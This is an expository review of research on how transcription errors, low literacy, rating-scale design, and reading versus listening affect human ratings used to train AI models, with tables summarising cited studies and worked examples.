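A typed choice is ready for training as soon as the rater clicks, but a spoken judgment must first be recorded, transcribed by speech recognition software, sometimes translated, and then coded. In coding, a person or a model decides what label the words imply. Suppose a rater says, "The second isn't bad, but I'd trust the first." The software may turn "isn't" into "is", which reverses the rater's opinion of the second answer. The recording may cut off early and keep only the praise for the second answer, or a careless coding rule may pick whichever answer the rater names first. Either mistake can produce a label that favours the second answer, and nothing in the dataset would show the error.

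Meitinger and colleagues examined Dutch recordings in which people explained a rating they had just given, though of the national economy rather than of AI outputs. Google's speech recognition software got about one word in five wrong. In 61% of answers, errors changed the meaning of at least one word, though not always of the whole answer. Background noise, often from a television, roughly doubled the error rate. The presence of other people also made changes of meaning more likely. The recordings date from 2020, and speech recognition has improved since.

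Newer software has its own faults. In *Transcribing and coding voice answers obtained in web surveys*, Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues (2026) ran Spanish recordings from 859 people through three speech recognition tools. The last column is the number of transcripts multiplied by the share that a human coder considered valid answers.

| Tool | Recordings with a transcript | Transcripts with added words | Transcripts with wrong words | Transcripts judged valid | Valid answers |
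|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 74% | 7% | 10% | 97% | about 617 |
| Whisper | Almost 100% | 28% | 5% | 80% | about 686 |
| Vosk | 90% | 13% | 90% | 94% | about 727 |

Google's transcripts look best, but Google returned nothing for a quarter of the recordings. Whisper returned text for almost all of them, though Revilla and colleagues suspect that it invented some of that text. An invented sentence is worse than a blank in rating data, because a developer may never notice a false answer but can ask the rater to repeat a missing one. Vosk got many words wrong but yielded the most valid answers. The ranking also changes with the language or the test. *Automatic speech-to-text transcription* (Höhne, Lenzner and Claassen, 2025) found Whisper more accurate than Google on German voice answers.

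Error rates are much higher in many languages with little training data, including some where speech would be most useful for reaching low-literacy raters. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) measured word error rates on unscripted speech in African languages. The table shows six of the 14 languages in its main comparison.

| Language | Sahara-v2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
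| Swahili | 7% | 8% |
| Kinyarwanda | 7% | 17% |
| Amharic | 25% | 25% |
| Yoruba | 27% | 30% |
| Igbo | 29% | 43% |
| Fulani | 35% | 73% |
| Average of all 14 | 24% | 32% |

The researchers work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2. They also used their best-performing model to find suspicious recordings and then removed some of them, which may have made that model look better than it is. The Fulani figures come from only 46 sentences. Even so, the gap between Swahili and Yoruba is large enough to matter. If a developer discards unclear transcripts, a panel that speaks both languages will lose far more of its Yoruba judgments than of its Swahili ones.

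*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 publicly available models on 39 African languages and found similar limits. The three most accurate models had median word error rates of 32% to 35%, but they got only about one character in ten wrong. Many of the wrong words must therefore be close to correct, with only a wrong ending, for example, and a coder who speaks the language could probably still follow the explanation. A translation program might not recover the meaning as easily.

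One misrecognised word changes a spoken score completely. Awobade and colleagues report error rates of 20% to 43% for sentences that contain numbers, but these rates count every word in the sentence, so they don't show how often the number itself was wrong. Gemini's rate was slightly lower for these sentences than for general speech (31% against 33%), while Sahara-v2's was higher (20% against 16%). Software that only has to tell "first" from "second", or recognise a number from one to five, should have a much lower error rate.

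Translation can reverse a judgment even when the transcript is perfect. A French rater who calls an answer "pas terrible" means it wasn't very good, but a word-for-word English translation is "not terrible", which sounds like faint approval. Coding the explanation in the rater's language avoids this problem, if the developer can find coders who speak it.

Coders also disagree about which answers are valid. Revilla and Couper's two human coders disagreed so often that a third had to decide. In the comparison of recognition tools, a human coder accepted 94% of Vosk's transcripts as valid answers, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, accepted 75% of the same transcripts. The human found missing words in 14% of them, and GPT-4o reported missing words in 98%. A developer who replaced the human coder with GPT-4o would therefore discard about a fifth more of the answers.

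A developer can avoid most of these steps for the label itself by having the rater press a key to choose an answer and speak only the explanation. A recognition error then cannot change which answer won. If the label must be spoken, the system can read it back ("You preferred the first answer. Is that right?") and record it only after the rater confirms. If the developer keeps the original audio, someone who speaks the language can check any explanation that contradicts its label.

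## Reading ability, schooling and the use of rating scales

A rater who hears an answer and scores it with a keypress still has to choose the option that best matches their opinion. People who have filled in many questionnaires do this almost automatically. They know that "agree" and "strongly agree" are steps on one scale, that they can choose only one, and that it doesn't have to match their opinion exactly. Researchers in Brazil, India and Nigeria have met many people who don't know these conventions. In all three countries interviewers asked the questions aloud, so replacing text with speech may not remove the difficulty.

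### Eighty interviews in Rio de Janeiro

In August 2023, social scientists from Brazil's national statistics institute interviewed 80 people in favelas, poor neighbourhoods that researchers can rarely enter because of violence. Most were mothers with very little education. The interviewers asked questions from a draft UNICEF survey about children's schooling, then asked the interviewees to explain their answers. *Survey Practice in Non-Survey-Literate Populations* (Massey, 2025) describes what went wrong.

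Some people wouldn't choose an option that didn't match their own words. One woman said that her child went to "the resource room". When the interviewer asked whether this was a regular or a special classroom, she repeated the name of the room. She knew that the room had only special pupils, but she chose "special" only after the interviewer asked again.

The opinion questions offered four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One woman chose "strongly agree", wanted to add "disagree" as well, and finally said she didn't know. Another objected, "If I say agree, it can't be more agree." Her reasoning is sound if agreement is all or nothing, like being married. The scale makes sense only to someone who already treats agreement as a matter of degree.

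Others wanted to tell their story. One woman's child needed company on the way to school because of police operations and shootings. Safety was on the list of reasons, but she picked "some other reason" so that she could describe the danger. Anyone who analysed only the chosen options would conclude that safety wasn't her reason. A rater who picks "other" as the fault in a chatbot's answer might likewise mean one of the listed faults.

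Embarrassment and fatigue also affected the answers. Some people gave a simple reply to hide that they hadn't understood, and one interviewer noticed a woman answering the opposite of what she thought. Another woman grew so tired that she answered only "agree" until the interviewers stopped.

Massey attributes these problems to unfamiliarity with surveys, but reports no reading test and no comparison group of experienced respondents, so poor reading could also be the cause. It is also unclear how many of the 80 had each difficulty. People had less trouble with factual questions about their own lives than with abstract opinions. A rater might therefore find "Did the answer tell you how long the rice keeps?" easier than "How helpful was the answer?", although the first question covers much less.

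### Rewriting the scale

Better wording can remove some of the difficulty. IDinsight's *Using the Likert Scale to understand open defecation in India* describes how the organisation, which collects evidence for social policy, rewrote its questions for rural Indians who often had latrines but didn't always use them. The table shows the options it considered for a statement about how hard a latrine is to keep clean.

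| Version | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Five, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | Never used |
| 1 | "Completely agree", "somewhat agree", "disagree" | People who couldn't read or write struggled to tell the first two apart, and the repetition irritated respondents |
| 2 | The same, with a picture of a traffic light | People tended to choose whatever the surveyor's finger landed on first |
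| 3 | "Yes, it is very difficult", "It is difficult but not very difficult", "It is not difficult at all" | People understood the options better, but the middle one still needed explaining |

The traffic-light scale failed partly because most respondents were farmers who didn't associate red, amber and green with anything. The surveyor's moving finger then gave them an easier way to answer, which introduced an order effect.

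In Version 3, each option is a complete statement, so a listener can judge "It is not difficult at all" without remembering the original statement or working out what "somewhat" applies to. Interviews take longer, however, because the surveyor reads four sentences for every question. Surveyors also stressed certain words to explain the middle option and watched people's body language to work out what they meant, which gives the surveyor some influence over the answer.

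IDinsight found that answers given with Version 3 were slightly better than those given with Version 2 at predicting whether people reported defecating in the open. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because IDinsight used one version before it tried to encourage latrine use and the other after. The later survey also appears to have had only seven of these questions instead of 20, so people may have been less tired.

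The final scale has two answers for people who find cleaning difficult and one for people who don't. IDinsight made it uneven on purpose because people were reluctant to admit anything their community might disapprove of. A developer could do the same for raters who are reluctant to criticise, with options such as "It didn't help at all", "It helped, but not much" and "It helped a lot". The scores would not be comparable with those from a balanced scale.

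The World Bank's *Do you agree or disagree?* describes a test of a survey of clinic patients in Nigeria, in which an interviewer explained the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" for one statement after another. On the second day, the survey team switched to offering only "agree" and "disagree".

David Evans and Anna Popova, who wrote the piece, then looked at what is lost by using a shorter scale. In one experiment they cite, 360 students responded to 60 statements on scales with two to 19 options, and did so again three weeks later. The number of options did not affect how consistent their answers were. A broader review favours seven options over five. Evans and Popova suggest that three are probably enough where longer scales are hard to explain, but most of the evidence comes from the United States and Europe.

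A short scale can hide differences between answers. If a rater finds one answer useful and another extremely useful, a yes-or-no question gives both the same score. Asking which of the two is better recovers the difference, and the rater doesn't have to understand a scale. However, a rater who declares a tie may mean "I couldn't tell" rather than that the two answers are equally good. In a British survey of about 3,000 people that Evans and Popova describe, most of those who chose "neither agree nor disagree" turned out to have no opinion.

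### Do people with less schooling agree more?

The woman who answered only "agree" showed an extreme form of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Survey researchers have long held that acquiescence is more common among people with less schooling. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* cites several studies that found it among less educated, poorer and older Americans. People in Spain, Italy and Greece also acquiesce more than people in Germany, France and England, according to research that *Clusters of cultures* cites.

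The effects of schooling may really be effects of cognitive ability. Most earlier studies used education as a substitute for cognitive ability, but Sturgis and Brunton-Smith (2023), in *Personality and Survey Satisficing*, measured it directly. They found that it had large effects on related habits, such as giving the same response to a whole series of questions.

Bad data can also distort the link. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, re-examined an online experiment in which Hill and Roberts asked Americans whether political claims were true. Randomly chosen respondents saw a claim such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and the rest saw its negation. The share who accepted the claim minus the share who rejected its negation measures acquiescence, because the two shares would be equal without it.

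Hill and Roberts reported more acquiescence among the less educated. But the data listed 14 people's education as −3105, a code for "none of the above", and the analysis treated this number as an extremely low level of schooling. When Cruz and colleagues removed those 14 people, the result reversed, and people with postgraduate degrees seemed to agree the most. One possible explanation was that some respondents claimed degrees they didn't have and answered carelessly. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment in 2025 on the same platform, Lucid, and on a higher-quality panel, Bovitz, where they could check people's education against the company's records.

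| Survey | People | Average acquiescence (points) | Change per level of education (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid, 2020, corrected | About 1,400 | 14.7 | +2.2 |
| Lucid, 2025 | 2,193 | 11.7 | +1.2 |
| Bovitz, 2025 | 3,036 | 4.9 | −0.3 (not significant) |

On the better panel, acquiescence was less than half as strong and had no significant link with education, so careless or dishonest respondents probably produced the odd result for postgraduates. A weaker version of the pattern remained on Lucid even among people who had passed every attention check.

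This doesn't settle whether people with little schooling agree more, because the link that Cruz and colleagues explained away ran in the opposite direction. Their Bovitz estimate also fits a modest version of the traditional finding. If the Bovitz panel used the same eight education levels as the original survey, acquiescence at the lowest level could be anywhere from about 6 points higher than at the highest level to about 2 points lower. The lowest group they show is "high school or less", and few weak readers would join a written online survey like theirs.

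Developers can largely avoid the problem by not asking raters whether they agree with a statement. Cruz and colleagues recommend giving people both versions of a claim and asking which is more likely to be true. In a rating task, "Was the answer helpful or unhelpful?" is safer than "The answer was helpful. Do you agree?"

If a task must use statements, the developer can give half the raters the opposite statement to estimate acquiescence. Suppose 20% of raters agree with anything, and of the others, 60% find an answer helpful and 40% find it unhelpful. Then 68% of the raters asked whether the answer was helpful will agree (20% plus 60% of the remaining 80%), and 52% of those asked whether it was unhelpful will agree (20% plus 40% of 80%). The two figures add up to 120%, and the extra 20% is the share who agree with anything.

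### Education in datasets of ratings

The main evidence on how education affects ratings of language is POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 judgments and rewritten texts from 1,484 people in the United States. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, matched the sample to the US population by sex, age and race, but not by education. Separate groups scored online comments for offensiveness, scored workplace emails for politeness, and highlighted the answers to questions in short passages. None of these texts came from a chatbot. The table compares people with degrees to people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma, after controlling for age, gender and race.

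| Task | Raters | College degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (0 to 1) | 459 | +0.027 | +0.060* |
| Offensiveness (1 to 5) | 262 | −0.015 | +0.052 |
| Politeness (1 to 5) | 506 | −0.145* | −0.135* |

*Statistically significant.

The reading task comes closest to a test of reading ability. Its score, F1, measures how much the words a rater highlighted overlap with a reference answer. It measures understanding imperfectly, because raters who found the right answer often highlighted too much text. Pei and Jurgens also checked 50 answers with less than perfect scores by hand, and in eight cases the rater was right and the reference was wrong.

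Education made no significant difference to offensiveness ratings, but people with degrees rated the same emails about 0.14 points less polite. For comparison, rewriting emails to be more polite raised the average score by 0.8 points. Pei and Jurgens suggest that education brings social status, which changes how polite a message seems. People without degrees might also just give higher scores in general, which can't be ruled out from the politeness ratings alone.

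These results are less certain than they look. The statistical model allowed for differences between texts, but apparently not for each rater judging many of them. Fifty scores from one strict rater provide less evidence about education than single scores from 50 raters. If raters' general strictness or skill accounted for 15% of the remaining variation, the margins of error would be about 2.9 times as wide for politeness, where each person judged 50 emails, and 1.5 times as wide for reading, where each answered ten questions. The politeness difference would still be fairly clear, but the reading difference would only just be significant.

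POPQUORN provides little evidence about low literacy, because the lowest education level in the analysis is a high school degree. Newer datasets don't fill this gap. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 31,250 human ratings of model outputs, but only from people with at least a high school diploma and English as their first language. *ELI-Why* (2025) records the education of 811 Americans who judged models' explanations, but education is only a rough guide to how well they read.

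In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used mouse movements to track raters' reading while they compared two answers. Raters reread an answer in about half of the trials, most often the one they eventually chose. Rereading was associated with higher agreement between raters, and long reading times with lower agreement. Raters may take longer because they read poorly or because the two answers are hard to compare. A short reading test at the start would help distinguish these explanations.

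Older studies are hard to reanalyse because they describe their raters only briefly. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave the raters' language proficiency for 24% of tasks and their training for 19%. Papers that used people to evaluate models left out more details than papers that used people to build datasets.

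### Separating reading from schooling

Even with a reading test, it would be hard to say why good and poor readers rate differently, because most good readers have spent years at school, where they also learned to take tests and answer questions that have no bearing on their lives.

The Vai of Liberia have their own script and learn it outside school, which gave researchers a rare chance to separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, tested more than 700 Vai adults. People with more schooling did better on sorting and reasoning tasks, but people who had learned only the Vai script did no better than people who couldn't read.

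Literacy did improve skills that Vai readers used regularly. They wrote letters to people in other towns, and explained a board game more fully than non-readers, both face to face and in a dictated letter. Because Vai writing has no spaces between words, readers say strings of syllables aloud until they recognise a word. Experienced readers were better than others at understanding recorded sentences with pauses between syllables, but had no advantage when the pauses came between whole words. On every task, some people who couldn't read got high scores.

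The Vai used their script mainly for letters and records, so the study reveals little about the effects of reading long explanations like a chatbot's. Later studies also differ on how much reading matters by itself. *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function* found that older Indians who couldn't read did worse on all kinds of cognitive tests, even though the participants averaged less than a year of schooling. Poverty and limited job opportunities could explain part of that difference. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* cites a comparison that included self-taught readers and people who had gone to school without learning to read, and found that literacy itself affected working memory. But *Schooling, Local Knowledge and Working Memory* found that memory in three hunter-gatherer societies was more closely related to schooling and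 number skills than to literacy.

For someone designing a rating task, which abilities the differences affect matters more than what causes them. *Footprints for the Future* (Kurvers, Van de Craats and van Hout, 2015) reviews studies of adults who never learned to read, usually because they never went to school.

| Ability | Little or no difference | Readers do better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Real words | Made-up words |
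| Memorising pairs of words | Pairs related by meaning | Pairs related by sound |
| Listing examples | Foods in a supermarket | Animals, or words that begin with "p" |
| Recognising | Familiar objects | Abstract figures |

Adults who can't read generally do well when they can rely on meaning and everyday knowledge, and less well when they have to attend to sounds or shapes alone. *Situated learning and logic* (Kurvers, 2017) cites an experiment in which adults who couldn't read repeated 92% of real words correctly, close to the readers' 98%, but only 33% of made-up words, compared with the readers' 99%. A drug name may be much like a made-up word to someone hearing it for the first time. A rater who can't read might therefore judge well whether advice about a fever makes sense, but be unable to recall which medicine each answer recommended.

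People who can read also remember longer strings of digits than people who can't, although years of schooling was the strongest predictor in a review covering 2,574 Spanish speakers. The two groups differ much less in memory for visual information, so showing a familiar object with each answer, such as a cup with the first and a key with the second, might help raters remember which answer was which.

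Adults with little literacy can also find it hard to judge wording separately from meaning. When researchers asked some whether the sentence "Mother's bike is stolen again" was correct, several said no, and one explained that nobody should steal a mother's bike. In some rating tasks, raters must judge how well an answer is written, regardless of whether its advice is good. A rater who doesn't separate the two would mark down a well-written answer for bad advice, and the developer would mistake the low score for a judgment about style.

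The best-known difference concerns syllogisms, in which a conclusion has to follow from the statements given. If all women in Markya are married and Fatma is not, does Fatma live in Markya? Adults who can't read often reply that they don't know Fatma. They seem to take it as an ordinary question about a real person, which doesn't mean they can't reason. In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, illiterate adults and adults with limited schooling both relied on their own experience at first, but both groups reasoned accurately when the researchers told them to imagine that the statements described a distant planet. Similar instructions might help raters judge whether a chatbot has kept to the facts of an invented story.

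### A worse measurement or a different preference?

When raters with less schooling give different scores, they may value different things, or the task may have measured their opinions badly. *Placebo Statements in List Experiments* (Ostwald and Riambau, 2019) found a clear case of bad measurement in Singapore. People were asked how many statements on a list were true, but not which ones. Some saw four statements, and others saw the same four plus one that was certainly false, about an invitation to dinner with the prime minister.

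The false statement should not have changed the count. Among people with a college education, the average was 1.74 with either list. Among the 146 people with primary schooling or none, it was 1.49 with the short list and 2.08 with the long one. Ostwald and Riambau suspect that some people picked a number near the middle instead of counting. A researcher who used only the short list would have concluded that fewer of the statements were true for people with little schooling than for college graduates, and one who used only the long list would have concluded the opposite.

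A rating task can include a similar check. Suppose that two groups of raters score answers from 1 to 5, and that one group is new to scales and rarely gives low scores. Both groups also score two reference answers, one excellent and one nonsensical. The position of any other answer between these two is

(its score − nonsense score) / (excellent score − nonsense score)

The table uses invented scores.

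| Answer | Experienced raters | Position | New raters | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 1.0 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Vague | 2.0 | 25% | 3.5 | 25% |
| Short | 3.0 | 50% | 4.8 | 90% |
| Detailed | 4.0 | 75% | 4.5 | 75% |
| Excellent | 5.0 | 100% | 5.0 | 100% |

The new raters score the vague answer 1.5 points higher than the experienced raters do, and the short answer 1.8 points higher, but the two gaps have different causes. Both groups place the vague answer a quarter of the way from nonsense to excellent, so they share an opinion of it and use the scale differently. The new raters rank the short answer above the detailed one, while the experienced raters rank it below. Leniency alone can't explain this, because a lenient rater would still put the answers in the same order as a strict one.

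Comparing scores from the same rater removes a general tendency to score high, but it doesn't correct for some raters leaving smaller gaps between answers. The experienced raters' scores for the detailed and vague answers differed by two points, while the new raters' scores differed by one. If the developer counted only gaps of at least 1.5 points as preferences, the new raters' preference would be left out of the data.

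Group averages can also hide opposite rating habits. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* describes research in which some young people used 4 and 5 far more often than 1 and 2 whatever the question, and others did the opposite. Adjusting each rater's scores separately would be better, though it needs several reference answers per rater to be reliable.

The adjustment also assumes that both groups recognised the nonsense. A rater who couldn't follow it might have given it a 3 because they were unsure. Asking raters what the answer told the user to do would help distinguish lenient raters from those who hadn't understood.

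Trouble using the rating scale always adds error to the ratings, but trouble reading an answer can be a legitimate reason to rate it lower. A farmer who reads slowly and will use the chatbot on a phone has good reason to prefer an answer short enough to finish. But if the developer wants to know which answer gives better advice, or plans a product that speaks, that preference is a less accurate guide because it partly reflects the effort of reading. To measure the effect of that effort, the developer could have some weak readers listen to both answers instead of reading them. Some good readers would have to listen too, because listening can itself change preferences.

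## Judgments of harm and offence

Hearing answers instead of reading them can change which one people prefer, but nobody knows whether it also changes how harmful they find an answer. Broukhim and colleagues left out offensive and safety-related material, which could have shown whether it does. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to rate the same harmful or borderline model output in both text and speech.

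Recent safety research on spoken AI mostly compares how models behave, not how raters judge them. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) tested whether models gave more toxic replies to spoken prompts than to the same prompts in writing. The differences were fairly small, with Phi4 more toxic after speech and Qwen2 more toxic after text. In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026), models answer aloud, but software transcribes the answers before they are scored for harm, so the score would not reflect it if a soothing voice made bad advice sound safe.

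The closest evidence about people comes from experiments with hateful remarks and moral dilemmas. None of this material came from a chatbot, so any conclusion about ratings of model outputs is an inference.

### Hateful remarks, read and heard

Neitsch and Niebuhr (2023), in *Die Erforschung geschriebener und gesprochener Hassrede im Deutschen*, had the same people read and hear the same German remarks. The researchers took 12 hateful posts from Twitter and Facebook, half about Muslims and half about foreigners in general, and wrote six variants of each. A professional speaker recorded all 84 remarks. Participants judged the written and spoken versions at least three days apart, with half starting with the written ones. They clicked once inside a square to show both how unacceptable they found a remark and how far its author should face consequences.

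Participants rated remarks that referred to the Holocaust most harshly overall, and rated ironic remarks and rhetorical questions most mildly. The table shows the four variants for which the researchers describe a clear difference between reading and listening.

| Variant | How the researchers made it | Rating when heard |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust reference | Added a sentence with such a reference | Harsher |
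| Call to action | Began the remark with a phrase such as "Let's" | Harsher |
| Irony | Turned the claim into mock praise | Milder |
| Rhetorical question | Added a question at the end | Milder |

Neitsch and Niebuhr conclude that tone of voice intensifies remarks whose wording is plainly hateful, and softens those in which tone signals irony or a rhetorical question. They suggest that the right tone could keep listeners from considering a remark hate speech even when readers do.

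The explanation is less convincing for irony. One remark claimed that Muslims are much more hard-working than Germans, which is an insult only if the audience recognises the irony, so an ironic tone should make the insult clearer and the rating harsher. Perhaps the speaker also sounded playful, or listeners took some of the mock praise literally.

It is also hard to tell how large or reliable these differences are, because the chapter gives neither the number of participants nor the average ratings for reading and listening. An early report on the project, *The perception and evaluation of written and spoken hate speech in German*, covered 18 people, 11 of whom had read the remarks first. None of the research had yet focused on people from the groups that the remarks attacked.

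The researchers then analysed the recordings of the original, ironic and Holocaust remarks. Remarks with harsher ratings tended to have lower pitch movements, a slower pace and a quieter, breathier or creakier voice. This combination is typical of "cold anger" rather than shouting. But the speaker used it most often for the Holocaust remarks, so the words may have caused some of the harsher ratings. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would need to record the same words in several tones.

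Readers also imagine a tone of voice as they read. For *Are Germans Better Haters Than Danes?* (2020), Neitsch and Niebuhr had Danish and German speakers read hateful posts aloud in a way meant to reveal the tone they heard in their heads. The tone varied with the type of remark and the group it attacked, and no single tone marked hate speech in general. The German readings sounded more hateful than the Danish ones. A rater who has to work out each word may not imagine the same tone as a fluent reader and so could miss sarcasm, although neither study tested this.

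Measurements of brain activity give mixed results on whether reading or listening affects people more. Neitsch and Niebuhr had 28 German students read and hear the 84 remarks while wearing a headband with electrodes. A measure they treat as a sign of stress was higher for reading. A measure of emotional intensity was higher for listening, except with irony and rhetorical questions. The negativity of the emotion did not differ significantly between the two. The experiment compared the remarks with a period of rest but not with harmless sentences, so some of these differences may come from reading and listening themselves.

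Both measures were lower in the half of the students who had their best friend in the room. This could matter for raters who work at home with relatives nearby, or who need a helper. But the students did not rate the remarks, and a calmer reaction does not necessarily mean a milder rating.

The German results suggest that audio could make some outputs seem more harmful to raters and others less. The voice would probably matter too. Text-to-speech software might hide the sarcasm in a reply by reading it in a flat tone, or make a blunt refusal sound threatening by reading it slowly and quietly.

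### Moral dilemmas by ear

Research on moral dilemmas compares reading and listening more directly, though it involves a different kind of judgment. In a Dutch experiment, 154 people heard three dilemmas and read three others, then said whether a proposed act was appropriate. Some of the acts sacrificed one person to save several, such as pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Others were dishonest, such as keeping the cash from a lost wallet. About half did the task in Dutch and the rest in English, which they spoke well.

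Participants approved of pushing the stranger 55% of the time when they heard the dilemma and 34% when they read it. This result is surprising, because if hearing a dilemma made it more emotional, we might expect listeners to approve less often. One proposed explanation is that reading was more tiring, because the text appeared one or two sentences at a time and readers had to click through it.

The 21-point gap may also be partly an artefact of which dilemmas people heard. Each person read one set of dilemmas and heard another, and the sets had unequal mixes of violence and dishonesty. The analysis allowed for that imbalance but not for other differences between individual dilemmas. If people more often heard the dilemmas that attract approval in either format, listening would appear to make them more permissive. Nearly all the participants were also highly educated.

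In the experiment, which was mainly about language, participants approved of the violent acts more often in English than in Dutch (52% against 37%), and this difference did not depend on whether they read or listened. Earlier evidence had suggested that using a foreign language changes moral choices only when people listen. A reanalysis of that evidence and a new experiment found no consistent effect of language, and no significant difference in its effect between text and audio.

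A speaker's accent may also affect moral judgments. Foucart and Brouwer (2021), in *Is There a Foreign Accent Effect on Moral Judgment?*, played two dilemmas to 435 people in their native language. In one, listeners could push a man off a footbridge to save five others, and in the other they could divert a train from five workers towards one.

| Listeners | Foreign accent | Willingness to sacrifice one person, compared with a native accent |
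|---|---|---|
| 184 Spanish | British | No significant difference |
| | Cameroonian | Higher |
| 251 Dutch | British | No significant difference |
| | Turkish | No significant difference |
| | French | Higher for the footbridge only |

The Cameroonian accent raised willingness by about 16 percentage points, if the reported coefficients are on a linear scale, as their small standard errors suggest. Difficulty understanding the speaker did not explain the difference, but only one woman recorded each accent, so something else about her voice could have caused it. A developer who reads outputs to raters in several regional accents should therefore compare the ratings across accents before treating them as equivalent.

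Adding pictures and sound can change which parts of a situation matter to people. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) asked people to judge traffic scenes presented either as text or as audio-visual simulations. Moral ratings differed by 1.97 points between good and bad outcomes in text, but by only 0.14 in the simulations. People rated good deeds higher than bad ones in the simulations, but lower in text. These results are a reason not to assume that a harm score transfers from one form of presentation to another, although the study did not test speech alone.

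### Ratings that change with the wording

A difference between reading and listening scores is hard to interpret if a rater would also score the same text differently next week. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used in RLHF are not settled preferences. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

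To measure this, the researchers searched two existing datasets for people who had contradicted themselves. They used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, which also supplied Broukhim and colleagues' prompts, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

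In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts rather than model outputs. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Overall, 36% of the pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

That figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves. The researchers found only seven suitable pairs of prompts, and in four of them they considered one prompt more harmful than the other. A rater who noticed the difference and scored the two prompts 20 points apart would count as inconsistent. On the three pairs with equivalent meanings, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

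Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters judged harm more leniently. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. When the researchers left out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. For example, if four raters called a prompt harmful and five called it harmless, leaving out three of the five would change the verdict to harmful by four votes to two.

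The 13 points are the difference in average rating between the more consistent and less consistent halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, though the paper also presents the 13 points as how much filtering shifts the average.

Consistent raters are not necessarily better judges of harm. Someone who scores every prompt at 95 or above can't have a gap of 15 points, but a gap that size is easy for someone who uses the middle of the scale. The measure may therefore classify severe raters as consistent, which alone would create some link between consistency and high harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

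### Would the filter remove weak readers?

No one appears to have tested whether a consistency filter would remove low-literacy raters more often than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little of the inconsistency, but they do not mention a reading test. Education made no significant difference to offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, but that result concerns average scores, and two groups can have the same average even if raters in one contradict themselves more often.

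A filter based on reworded prompts could plausibly disadvantage weak readers. One version of the reactor request mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". A weak reader might understand only the first. The two scores would then differ because of the vocabulary, even if the rater had a firm opinion about sabotaging reactors.

However, a rater who gives up and scores everything at 100 would look perfectly consistent. The filter could therefore remove weak readers who try to judge each prompt and keep those who don't. Suppose 25 of 100 raters are weak readers, and the filter removes 20 of them and 30 of the other 75. Weak readers would fall from 25% of the panel to 10%, but some of the remaining five might have stopped reading.

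Researchers could give good and weak readers a reading test and then a set of outputs to rate for harm. They would repeat some outputs later unchanged and others reworded, and each person would read part of the set and hear the rest. The researchers could then compare how many good and weak readers the filter removes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a filter that removes 70% of weak readers and 50% of good ones, they would need about 90 people in each group, or 180 in total, which is almost twice as many as in PluriHarms.

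If weak readers contradicted themselves more than good readers when reading the outputs but not when listening to them, the likely cause would be difficulty with the text, and a developer could let them listen instead of removing them. If they contradicted themselves more whether reading or listening, the cause might be the rating scale, the vocabulary or unsettled opinions. Comparing ratings of the unchanged and reworded outputs would help to identify vocabulary problems.

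### Three reasons for a different harm rating

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their chest hurts after a heavy meal. The chatbot replies that this is usually heartburn and an antacid may help, but that they should call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm or jaw or they feel short of breath. Most raters read this answer and give it a harm score of about 30 out of 100, but one gives it 80. That rater may have misunderstood the answer, heard a tone that the text lacks, or applied a different standard.

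A weak reader who stops after the antacid, or a listener whose attention lapses before the warning, might conclude that the chatbot offered someone with chest pain only an antacid. A score of 80 would be reasonable if that were the whole answer. Misunderstanding can also lower a score, since a rater who took in only the warning might think the chatbot just told the person to call an ambulance.

The developer can check the rater's understanding by asking when the person should call an ambulance. If the rater doesn't know, someone can explain the part they missed and ask for a new score. If the score then falls from 80 to 40, misunderstanding probably accounts for most of the difference from the other raters. It may not account for all 40 points, because the explanation draws attention to the warning and the rater may feel pressure to agree.

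A rater who understood every word may still have heard a cheerful voice deliver the warning as casually as the tip about antacids, which could make the warning sound like a formality and the whole answer seem careless. A more serious voice might lower the harm score even if the words stayed the same. The high score is useful if the developer plans to release a product with the cheerful voice, but misleading if users will read the answer.

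The third possibility is that the rater understood the answer, wasn't influenced by the voice, and believes a chatbot should send anyone with chest pain straight to a doctor. A rater who lives four hours from the nearest clinic might score the same answer at 10, because advice on what to do at home is valuable there, and neither rater would be mistaken.

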